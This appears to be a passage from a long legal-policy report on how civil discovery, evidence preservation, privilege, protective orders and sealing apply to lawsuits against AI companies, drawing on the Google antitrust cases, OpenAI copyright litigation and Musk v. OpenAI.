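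The most severe sanctions require a finding that the company acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation"; gross negligence is not enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost chats were unfavorable, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, or end the case in the plaintiff's favor. The committee reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably expected it to hurt their case, while careless people lose helpful messages as well as harmful ones. Once intent is found, the court does not need to find prejudice separately, though the judge can still choose a milder remedy.

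Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California state court, where a statute generally protects a party that loses electronic information through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems, much as the federal rule did before 2015. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a case about a school's lost surveillance video, an appeals court held that this protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, which it took to mean probable or likely. The messages from 2027 in the example would therefore probably be beyond reach in California too. If California jurors decide that a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence, they may also infer that the evidence was unfavorable to that party.

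### What Google's employees learned to do

The best evidence on how a technology company adapts to discovery comes from three antitrust cases against Google. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo in September 2008 urging them to think twice before writing about "hot topics". Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, a critic's compilation of court filings, reports that the memo also made "off the record" the default for the company's instant messages. Google deleted those chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Chats with history on generally lasted 30 days to 18 months, according to the Justice Department, which asked for sanctions in February 2023.

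Google kept the 24-hour default even for employees under a legal hold. It left each of them to decide whether a conversation might be relevant and, if so, to change the setting. Few seem to have done so. An expert hired by Texas and other states suing Google over its advertising business calculated that at least 18,566 of the 21,269 messages in a log, or 87 percent, were lost. He found no employee in the log who had personally switched history on. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified in another of the cases that he knew such chats disappeared after a day even when a hold required the company to keep them. He had also asked in one group chat to turn the history off.

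The Justice Department alleged that Google kept deleting chats every day until February 8, 2023, more than two years after the department sued the company.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had sued Google in California over its control of the Android app store, and that case produced the toughest ruling. Judge James Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant evidence. He later wrote in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* that employees widely understood that they should discuss sensitive subjects in ways that avoided preservation. In December 2023 he told jurors that they had seen evidence that chats were deleted "with the intent to prevent their use in litigation" and that they could infer that the chats were unfavorable to Google, as The Blaze reported. Donato thought the record "amply warranted" something stronger than this permissive instruction, according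 to the *Amicus Brief* of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies. The jury found for Epic, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in McKeown's opinion in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025). Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so the effect of the instruction is unknown.

Judge Amit Mehta decided the federal government's internet search case against Google without a jury. In August 2024 he ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist, but he declined to punish it for the deleted chats because an adverse inference would not have changed his conclusion. He was still "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid a paper trail, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. He also warned that a company that leaves it to employees to preserve evidence "does so at its own peril", according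 to the Deccan Herald (2024).

Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in April 2025 in the government's case over online advertising. She wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" for the rules on spoliation might well deserve a sanction. But she too had found Google liable on the evidence that survived, and she imposed no sanction "at this juncture", Tech Policy Press reported.

Mehta's opinion is the most useful for predicting what AI companies might do. In earlier monopoly cases, notably the one against Microsoft, prosecutors had found executives writing openly about crushing competitors. Google learned from this and, in Mehta's words, "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". It told them to avoid phrases such as "market share" and metaphors about war or winning. It also told them to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive subjects, and its outside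 lawyers then withheld tens of thousands of documents as privileged, though these turned out not to be. An AI company could as easily teach its staff not to write "unsafe" or "we skipped the test", and this would not break the rules on spoliation, which cover only evidence that already exists.

Google lost all three cases despite deleting messages, but antitrust plaintiffs can prove a good deal from contracts, payments and market data. A plaintiff who wants to know why a company dropped a safety test depends much more on what employees told one another. Mehta and Brinkema saw no need for a sanction because the government was winning anyway, but an adverse inference would matter most to a plaintiff who was losing because the messages were missing.

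In January 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department added explicit language on disappearing messages and workplace chat tools to their standard preservation letters and document demands.

### Preservation fights in the AI cases

In the broadest known preservation order against an AI company, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve and set aside ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order came in a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times had filed in December 2023. It covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase and even data that privacy laws required it to erase, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises to users, whose deleted chats it normally removes within 30 days. A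 few days later, Wang refused to reconsider, saying it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

On October 9, 2025, the court approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs under the order, as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving data from selected accounts. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million logs.

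This episode shows that a judge can override a deletion schedule, even one that protects customers' privacy. But the order came more than sixteen months after the suit began and could not recover chats that OpenAI had already erased. Unlike internal messages, output logs also can't show who at a company relaxed a chatbot's rule or why, though they can show that the chatbot behaved worse afterward, which would help an injured user prove causation.

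OpenAI has since made its own accusation, telling a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, in early February 2026 that xAI had directed its employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages, even though xAI was planning to sue. X and xAI are the plaintiffs in that case, the antitrust suit over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. OpenAI said the two companies had produced no emails, texts or Signal messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*. It asked the judge to ban disappearing messages at both companies and appoint a neutral forensic inspector. The court had not ruled when Storyboard18's *OpenAI accuses Musk’s xAI of deleting evidence in escalating antitrust legal battle* described the requests that month. If the accusation is true, xAI would have little excuse, because a company preparing to sue knows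 that a lawsuit is coming.

Apple filed a trade-secrets suit in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI and two former Apple employees had taken confidential information to help build OpenAI's hardware. Apple asked for some documents before discovery began. OpenAI denied having or wanting Apple's secrets, according to Samaa TV's *Apple seeks preliminary injunction against OpenAI in trade secrets case*. It also argued that discovery would begin soon enough anyway, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Opposes Early Discovery In Apple Trade Secret Suit* (2026).

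On October 13 Judge Edward Davila granted part of the request. *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (Schliep, 2026) reported that he called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken". He ordered the defendants to hand over forensic images (exact copies of a device's storage) and the guides OpenAI used to interview candidates from Apple. He also ordered production of the messages that Chang Liu, one of the two former employees, had exchanged with a colleague on the messaging app LINE since January 1. TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) reported that the judge saw a concrete danger that evidence would be destroyed. He did not find that OpenAI had destroyed anything. He left Apple's broader request for research files on batteries and metal finishes to ordinary discovery.

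### Private phones and AI meeting notes

The LINE messages matter because a company's retention schedule and legal hold work best on systems the company runs. If two safety managers discuss a launch on Signal, the only copies may be on their phones, and a timer may delete those within days. A company must hand over documents within its "possession, custody, or control", and federal courts disagree about when that includes messages on an employee's phone. Some courts ask whether the employer has a legal right to the messages, and others ask whether it could get them in practice. Apple avoided part of the problem by suing Liu personally. A plaintiff who sues only the company can subpoena the employee, but the messages may be gone by then, and the company can argue that it never controlled them. That argument would be weak if managers had told staff to use the app.

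AI note-takers, by contrast, create records that would not otherwise exist. A meeting to approve a new model used to leave a calendar entry and perhaps a page of someone's notes. Microsoft, Zoom and others now sell tools that transcribe a meeting and write a summary within minutes. A transcript of the meeting at which a company dropped a safety test would be more informative than most emails, because it would show who objected, what evidence they cited and who overruled them.

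An AI-written meeting summary is less reliable than the recording or transcript. The model can attribute a remark to the wrong person or reduce a serious objection to "some discussion of risk". If the company deletes the recording and transcript after 30 days but keeps the summary, nobody can check the summary against what was said, and a witness can blame an embarrassing sentence on the software.

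Google's history suggests how a cautious company would respond. It could switch off the note-taking software for sensitive meetings or set transcripts to delete quickly, and both would be lawful until it had reason to expect a suit. Employees who know the software is running may also keep their doubts for unrecorded conversations. But a company can't fully control the copies. Transcripts may be stored on a vendor's servers or in an employee's personal account, and an outside consultant who joined the call may have used a note-taker too. A plaintiff can subpoena the consultant's copy even after the company has lawfully deleted its own.

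## What must be handed over and what the public sees

A plaintiff may never receive a safety memo even if it survives deletion, and the public never sees most of what plaintiffs do receive. Take again the company that dropped a safety test in March 2027, two years before its chatbot's advice seriously injured a user. Suppose the engineer who ran the test wrote a memo that month, reporting that the model had repeatedly given dangerous medical advice during the test and urging the company to keep the test. She sent the memo to the head of product, copied in a company lawyer and saved it in a project folder that the deletion schedule did not cover. The user has now sued in a federal court in California, claiming defective design and negligence.

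### Relevance and proportionality

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1), a party can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense, as long as the demand is proportional to the needs of the case. The company's lawyers decide first what fits each request. If the user's lawyers think the company is withholding material, they can ask a magistrate judge, who usually handles such disputes, to compel production. The losing side can then take its objections to the district judge in charge of the case.

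The memo is relevant here because it concerns the danger that injured the user, but it might not be relevant in a different suit against the same company. In The New York Times' copyright suit, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for material on the newspaper's own use of AI tools. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang denied the request because fair use depends on what the defendants did with the articles (SDNY Blog, *Magistrate Judge Wang*). By contrast, a California magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Elon Musk documents about the board's brief firing of Sam Altman, finding them relevant to his charitable-trust and fraud claims (Eslinger 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). A plaintiff can obtain documents about a safety decision only if they are relevant to a claim or defense in the suit.

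The judge decides whether a discovery request is proportionate by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. A two-page memo costs almost nothing to copy, so the parties usually argue about the cost of finding it.

Judges can approve very large demands. The news organizations suing OpenAI asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations out of the tens of billions the company had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed handing over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Judge Wang rejected this. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the plaintiffs' own admission, more than 99.99 percent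 of the conversations had nothing to do with their claim that ChatGPT's answers copied their works.

District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed Wang's order on January 5, 2026. Conversations that reproduced none of the plaintiffs' work could still show whether ChatGPT competes with it, which matters to fair use. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but thought the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect it. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it installed a filter to block copies of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The same reasoning would help a plaintiff who wanted conversations from before and after a company relaxed a safety rule, even though most would show nothing harmful.

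### Whose files the company searches

Lawyers search only the files of certain people, called custodians, for certain terms, and the two sides negotiate both lists. If the custodians include the head of product, the engineer's memo will probably turn up. If they include only top executives, or if the memo calls the test by an internal code name, the search may miss it, and the user's lawyers will not know what they are missing.

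OpenAI agreed to review up to 667,000 documents in the copyright litigation. It had produced 26,971 by July 2025, according to the news organizations' figures cited in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (Wang, 2025). Discovery was still under way, and many documents that match a search term turn out to be irrelevant, so the low proportion is not suspicious in itself.

Messages on employees' phones have caused more trouble. OpenAI first argued that California labor law barred it from asking employees for messages on their personal social media accounts. Wang rejected that argument in December 2024. OpenAI's lawyers then sent 19 custodians an online survey asking whether they used texts or social media for potentially relevant messages, and did not investigate further when six said no. In *Opinion & Order*, Wang (2025) wrote that relying on employees' answers might have fallen short of what the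 rules require. But OpenAI had since interviewed its custodians and produced more documents as a result, so she did not pursue the matter.

Wang was less forgiving about Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Their personal lawyers had first removed whatever they considered purely personal from the two men's messages, without listing what they took out, and OpenAI's lawyers in the case saw only the rest. Wang called this inappropriate because the personal lawyers were in effect deciding what was relevant, although they had no role in the case and did not answer to the court. She ordered OpenAI's lawyers to run the search terms again and give the plaintiffs a log explaining each personal redaction. In a suit over a loosened safety policy, a chief executive's texts might be the only evidence of why he overruled the safety team.

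A plaintiff has some ways around a bad search. One is to seek documents from a former employee. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) reported that Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, had to give Musk a memo about Brockman that the board had reviewed before it fired Altman. A plaintiff can also make the company send a representative to testify on its behalf. The representative could identify who took part in a decision, but this depends on the company preparing the witness. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reported that in March 2026 Wang found OpenAI's representative, Vinnie Monaco, insufficiently prepared. She also found that the pattern of objections and his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

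### Privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The company's lawyers decide what to withhold on this ground and list it in a privilege log, which gives each document's author, recipients, date and subject. If the other side challenges an entry, a federal judge can read the document in private and decide whether it is privileged.

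On October 1, 2025, Wang rejected most of the privilege claims that the authors and news organizations had challenged. OpenAI had to produce Slack messages and emails about training its models, expanding its collection of books and deleting material from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen) (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025)). OpenAI had withheld an entire Slack conversation among ten people about the LibGen deletion, although in most of it nobody asked for legal advice. The only lawyer active in it was Jason Kwon, who renamed the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025). A search for "libgen" would miss the new name. Wang held that renaming a channel is not legal advice.

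Some of the disputed messages concerned "model safety and training". In some of these, employees talked about ignoring their lawyers' advice, or asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, but didn't reveal the advice or the question. According to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, Wang made OpenAI produce those messages but let it withhold passages that set out the lawyers' concerns. OpenAI also argued that one Slack channel was privileged because the company's general counsel had ordered it created for legal advice, but Wang judged the channel's messages one by one.

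Under this approach, the engineer's memo is not privileged just because a lawyer received a copy. If the engineer used one paragraph to ask the lawyer whether dropping the test would breach a contract, the company could black out that paragraph but would have to produce the rest.

The authors also wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the pirated books. An employee had downloaded them from LibGen in 2018. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022. In March 2024 its outside lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". But in January 2025 Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer testifying for OpenAI, said that lawyers had taken part in the decision, and on instructions he refused to say more. OpenAI withdrew its lawyers' explanation that June. By the end of July it said it did not believe it had any unprivileged reasons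 for the deletion.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the lawyers' communications about the deletion. She held that the company had waived the privilege by disclosing one of its supposedly privileged reasons and by repeatedly changing its position. In her view, it had also put its good faith at issue by denying that it infringed copyright willfully. She thought the communications could help show willfulness, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 per work.

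Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that Stein told OpenAI at a January 2026 hearing that its wavering was "not a good look". Three weeks later, he set Wang's order aside. He reasoned in his *Opinion & Order* (2026) that mentioning "non-use" revealed nothing privileged because it was not legal advice. He also found that OpenAI had expressed itself clumsily but had always claimed privilege for its lawyers' communications, and that denying willfulness was different from claiming an honest belief that the conduct was legal. Stein agreed with Wang that the plaintiffs had not shown grounds for the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud.

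To keep its legal advice secret, OpenAI had to give up arguing that it believed its conduct was lawful, because a party cannot rely on legal advice and also hide it. Stein added that OpenAI's lawyers had been wrong to stop Trinh from answering a question about unprivileged facts. After almost two years of argument, the authors suing OpenAI had learned when it deleted the datasets and who took part in the decision, but the only reason they had for the deletion was one that OpenAI had withdrawn. A government agency that tried to defend a decision with only a withdrawn reason would normally lose.

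### Safety reviews run by lawyers

An AI company could use the same privilege to keep a safety review out of court. Its general counsel would commission the review to advise on legal risk. The engineers would send their findings only to the lawyers, who would tell managers whether they could go ahead. The engineers' memos would then be confidential messages to lawyers who needed them to give advice. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington protected a military contractor's internal fraud investigation because legal advice was one of its significant purposes. Federal courts in California and New York ask whether legal advice was the main purpose, which makes the privilege harder to claim for a test the company would have run anyway.

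California's state courts may offer a company more protection. Wang, a federal judge, could read OpenAI's Slack messages to decide which were privileged. The California Supreme Court held in *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009) that a state judge generally cannot make a company reveal a communication to make that decision. The judge may therefore have to rely on the privilege log and on testimony about the review's purpose.

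In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects what employees tell a company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. The user's lawyers could therefore still question the engineer under oath about what the test had found.

Whether a company must hand over an internal review can depend on how it set the review up, as two data breaches show. After a breach in 2019, a law firm for the bank Capital One hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, though Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work. Capital One argued that the report was prepared for litigation, which can protect a document even when it contains no legal advice. A federal court ordered the bank to produce the report, finding that the bank would have commissioned much the same one anyway. After a breach in 2013, the retailer Target ran one investigation for ordinary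 business purposes and another for its lawyers, and it was able to withhold most of the second from the plaintiffs.

A company that withholds a safety review as privileged also cannot use it at trial to answer a claim of carelessness by showing the jury how thoroughly it examined the model. That may be the best practical reason to keep ordinary safety work away from company lawyers.

### Protective orders

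If these objections fail, the company gives the memo to the user's lawyers, most likely under a protective order that the two sides have drafted and the judge has signed. The order lets the company mark documents confidential. A stricter label, "attorneys' eyes only", generally bars even the opposing party from reading them, so the injured user might never see the memo. By July 2025 OpenAI had put that label on roughly 13,500 documents, about half of those it had produced in the copyright litigation. When the news organizations wanted to show some of them to their executives, OpenAI proposed that they pick at most 500, which it could then dispute. Wang saw no reason the two sides could not sort the documents together.

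The public has no general right to see what the parties exchange. Under federal rules, the parties may not file discovery material with the court until they use it in the case. A court can also order them to keep it private. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), Keith Rhinehart, the leader of a small religious group in Washington State, had sued two newspapers for defamation. The trial judge ordered the group to disclose information about its donors and members but barred the papers from publishing it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not violate the First Amendment, because the papers would get the information only through a court order and pretrial discovery had never been a public part of a trial. The papers could still print the same facts if they learned them elsewhere.

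The user's lawyers therefore cannot give the memo to a reporter while the protective order covers it. They can challenge the label, and the company must then show good cause for keeping it. But challenging thousands of labels takes time, and a lawyer who can already use a document in the case has little reason to fight for the public's right to read it.

### Filing and sealing

Once a lawyer attaches the memo to a motion, the public presumptively has a right to read it, as with anything else filed in court. Anyone who wants it sealed must persuade the judge. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, set the standard in *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), a police detective's suit over retaliation for reporting misconduct. To seal a document attached to a motion that could decide the case, the judge needs "compelling reasons" backed by specific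 facts. Embarrassment or the risk of further lawsuits is not enough. If the motion is a lesser one, such as a motion about discovery, the judge needs only good cause to seal the documents attached to it.

In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered which standard applies to sealing documents filed with important motions that do not decide a case. Car owners had asked for an early order making Chrysler warn customers about an allegedly faulty electrical part. Chrysler filed documents under seal, and a safety group intervened to unseal them. The trial judge applied the weaker standard because the request could not end the case. The appeals court overturned that ruling and required compelling reasons for sealing whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related to the merits". Under this rule, the engineer's memo could stay sealed if her company's opponents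 used it only in a dispute over search terms, but probably not if they used it to oppose summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial.

Rulings on technology companies' internal rules suggest that courts do enforce the stricter standard. The Volokh Conspiracy (2024), a legal blog, reported that a judge in a suit against Meta refused to let the company black out its general policies on sexual content. Meta made only "vague arguments" and did not explain how publication would hurt its competitive position or teach anyone to evade its moderators. In *Wiwynn Corporation v. X Corp* (2025), a federal judge in northern California held that a confidentiality clause did not justify keeping a contract sealed. An AI company would probably have a good case for hiding prompts that still get around its safeguards, but a much weaker one for hiding the engineer's objection to dropping the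 test.

When both parties are content with a seal, a judge may hear little argument for openness. Part of the record in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia suit, was sealed from November 2024 until April 2025. The judge opened it after a request from a technology law clinic at New York University, which had no stake in the case, and neither side objected (*Order Unsealing Records* (2025)). In the New York copyright litigation, the authors and OpenAI both filed summary-judgment briefs in September 2026, but the public can read only redacted versions (*Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026); *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026)).

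### What a jury sees

Exhibits that lawyers show a jury in open court usually become public, but the judge first decides which ones the jury may see. Judges often exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that its contents are true. But a plaintiff can use what an employee wrote about her own work while she was employed, such as the engineer's memo, as evidence against the company.

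Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was less willing to admit evidence from outside OpenAI's files when she prepared Musk's case against the company for trial. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) excluded a series of May 2024 posts in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. The date and description fit Jan Leike's complaint about safety and "shiny products". The order also excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's firing, but it allowed testimony from two former directors about an article they had written.

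The same order kept out the findings of a law firm that had investigated Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that it had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm. Gonzalez Rogers did not want the trial to become a dispute about the quality of the investigation. Like the rule against after-the-fact justification, this makes it hard for a company to defend an earlier decision to a jury by citing a favorable review.

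The judge allowed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to testify about the risks of AI and companies' incentives to pursue it despite those risks. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic because it relied on other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction. In May 2026 the jury heard Musk's lawyer question Brockman about a 2017 entry in his private journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

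### Evidence that moves between lawsuits

Documents and testimony from one case can reach plaintiffs in another without becoming public. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs portions of Brockman's journal, which had surfaced in Musk's suit. On May 21, shortly after OpenAI won that suit, she also ordered it to hand over the deposition transcripts of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and the person OpenAI had chosen to testify for the company (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs' motion to get depositions* (2026)). Their testimony might be inconsistent with OpenAI's position on whether it used copyrighted works commercially, a factor in fair use (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026)).

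OpenAI argued that the order did not cover the exhibits that went with the testimony. Magistrate Judge Wang gave the company until 5 p.m. the next day to produce them or pay $100 a day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026). The fine would have been negligible for OpenAI, but ignoring a judge's order can lead to much harsher penalties.

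If a second user suffered the same injury in 2030, that user's lawyers could ask for the engineer's memo by name instead of hoping a search would find it. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the Ninth Circuit encouraged sharing discovery between related cases because it saves the parties from repeating the work. The new plaintiff must still show that the material is relevant, and another protective order can keep it from the public.

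### Settlements

The court had scheduled Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies for trial in November 2026. In January 2026 she and several other families agreed to settle on undisclosed terms with the company, its founders and Google. Her lawyers thus lost the chance to show internal documents to a jury or attach them to a summary-judgment motion. Protective orders commonly require lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents when a case ends, so a settlement can leave few copies outside the company.

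The public record of Garcia's case therefore consists mostly of her allegations and the judge's ruling that they could proceed. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had claimed her son's last conversations with its chatbot as trade secrets and had not let even her see them.

It would be unfair to expect a bereaved mother to refuse a settlement so that the public can read a company's emails. A statute in Florida, where she sued, voids agreements to conceal a public hazard but does not require the parties to publish everything disclosed in discovery.

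Minnesota's settlement with the cigarette companies did make internal documents public. The state and the insurer Blue Cross had sued the companies in 1994, and their lawyers demanded research and marketing papers going back decades. The companies had run some scientific projects through lawyers and claimed privilege for the results. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick found that they had abused the privilege and ordered them to hand over about 39,000 documents, partly under the crime-fraud exception, which did not apply to OpenAI. In May 1998, as the trial was ending, the companies agreed to pay more than $6 billion and to keep tens of millions of pages open to the public in a Minneapolis warehouse. That November, a settlement with 46 states required them to put documents online too.

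The University of California, San Francisco now runs an online archive of more than 14 million documents, mostly from the tobacco industry's files. Researchers have used it to show that the companies knew smoking caused cancer and was addictive while publicly denying both. The archive is unusually rich, but much of it became public decades after the decisions it documents, too late to help people who had smoked in the meantime.

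An injured user or a family rarely has Minnesota's leverage, since an AI company can afford to pay a single plaintiff well for silence. State attorneys general are in a better position. California and Florida could insist on publication in any settlement with OpenAI, though they would probably have to accept less money or weaker safety commitments in return.

### Discovery as a substitute for regulation

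Some legal scholars think discovery does part of a regulator's job. In *When All Else Fails* (2007), Wendy Wagner notes that manufacturers know the most about their products' dangers and have little reason to tell regulators. A plaintiff's lawyer working for a share of the damages has a strong reason to look for the missing information, and discovery provides the means. Wagner treats injury suits as a backup that can expose a risk and prompt a slow agency to act. California's dealings with OpenAI lend her view some support, since the state sued after complaining that its subpoena had yielded little.

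Congress relies on private plaintiffs to enforce many statutes, including civil rights and antitrust laws, but gives them no power to investigate before they sue. Diego Zambrano's *Discovery as Regulation* (2020) argues that discovery serves as their version of an agency's subpoena. The prospect of disclosure influences how a whole industry behaves, including companies that nobody has sued, so a judge who compares the cost of discovery only with the value of the case at hand overlooks much of its benefit.

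His argument works best for statutes that Congress designed for private enforcement, and Congress has passed none on AI safety. A negligence suit over a chatbot might deter other companies just as well, but deterrence does not always lead to safer conduct. Google, for example, responded to the risk of disclosure by teaching its employees to write less.

The oldest objection to discovery is its cost. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued in *Discovery as Abuse* (1989) that parties can demand documents mainly to make the other side spend money, and that judges know too little about a case at that stage to tell these demands from useful ones. In a 2010 survey by groups that favor limits on lawsuits, large companies reported producing an average of almost five million pages in major cases that went to trial, of which fewer than 5,000 became exhibits. The companies had an interest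 in the result. A 2009 Federal Judicial Center survey of lawyers found that the median cost of a federal case with discovery, including lawyers' fees, was only $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. But a suit over an AI company's safety decisions would cost far more than the median, and few injured people could pay for one without a lawyer who works for a share of the damages.

Discovery is also selective, because plaintiffs sue over injuries that courts will compensate and choose defendants who can pay. Rivals, newspapers, families and states have all sued OpenAI, so the public has learned much more about it than about most of its competitors. Lawyers then choose the most damaging documents as exhibits and need not publish those that best explain a decision. *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), edited by W. Kip Viscusi, raises a related concern that lawsuits can set policy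 without the broad weighing of costs and benefits expected of a legislature or an agency.

Musk's case somewhat supports the complaint about abuse. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in July 2025 that Musk and OpenAI "have repeatedly over-litigated this case", according to MLex's *OpenAI defenses in Musk lawsuit over nonprofit status narrowed by US judge* (2025). OpenAI also used the suit to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized it, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. One was Encode, a small advocacy group that had filed a brief on Musk's side. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the subpoena also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill. A small nonprofit can spend a good part of its budget answering such a subpoena, which costs OpenAI very little to send.

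## What Musk v. OpenAI revealed about safety decisions

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended in May 2026 with a finding that he had sued too late. At trial, the jury heard former executives and directors testify about how Sam Altman, the chief executive, had dealt with his colleagues and his board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her something untrue about whether a new model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that reviews new models before release. No court has ruled on whether her account is correct.

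### The suit and how it ended

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He first sued OpenAI in California state court at the end of February 2024, alleging breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices, as Fortune (2024) reported. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, told the magazine that the claims were unlikely to succeed but that this might not matter to Musk, who was getting his story on the record.

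Musk dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the removal of both men from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI (2025) replied in its answer and counterclaims that Musk had quit because the other founders would not give him control or merge the organization into Tesla, his car company, and that he had paid far less than the $1 billion he had pledged.

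The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk testified first and presented himself as a champion of AI safety. OpenAI countered that he had been content with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

On May 18, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported that his claims could cover harm no earlier than August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the count, and that the jurors found any harm to him had come before then. Because the jury was advisory, the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the finding and dismissed the suit. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, according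 to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*.

Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. That summer, his company xAI appealed to the same court in a separate suit that accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

### Murati's account of the safety board

The jury watched Murati's video deposition on May 6, 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026),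 drawing on The Verge's coverage. She said she sent the model to the board anyway.

The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on November 6, 2023, eleven days before the directors fired Altman. OpenAI's lawyer named it when she asked Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist in 2023, about the same episode in his deposition on October 1, 2025. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors in autumn 2023, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

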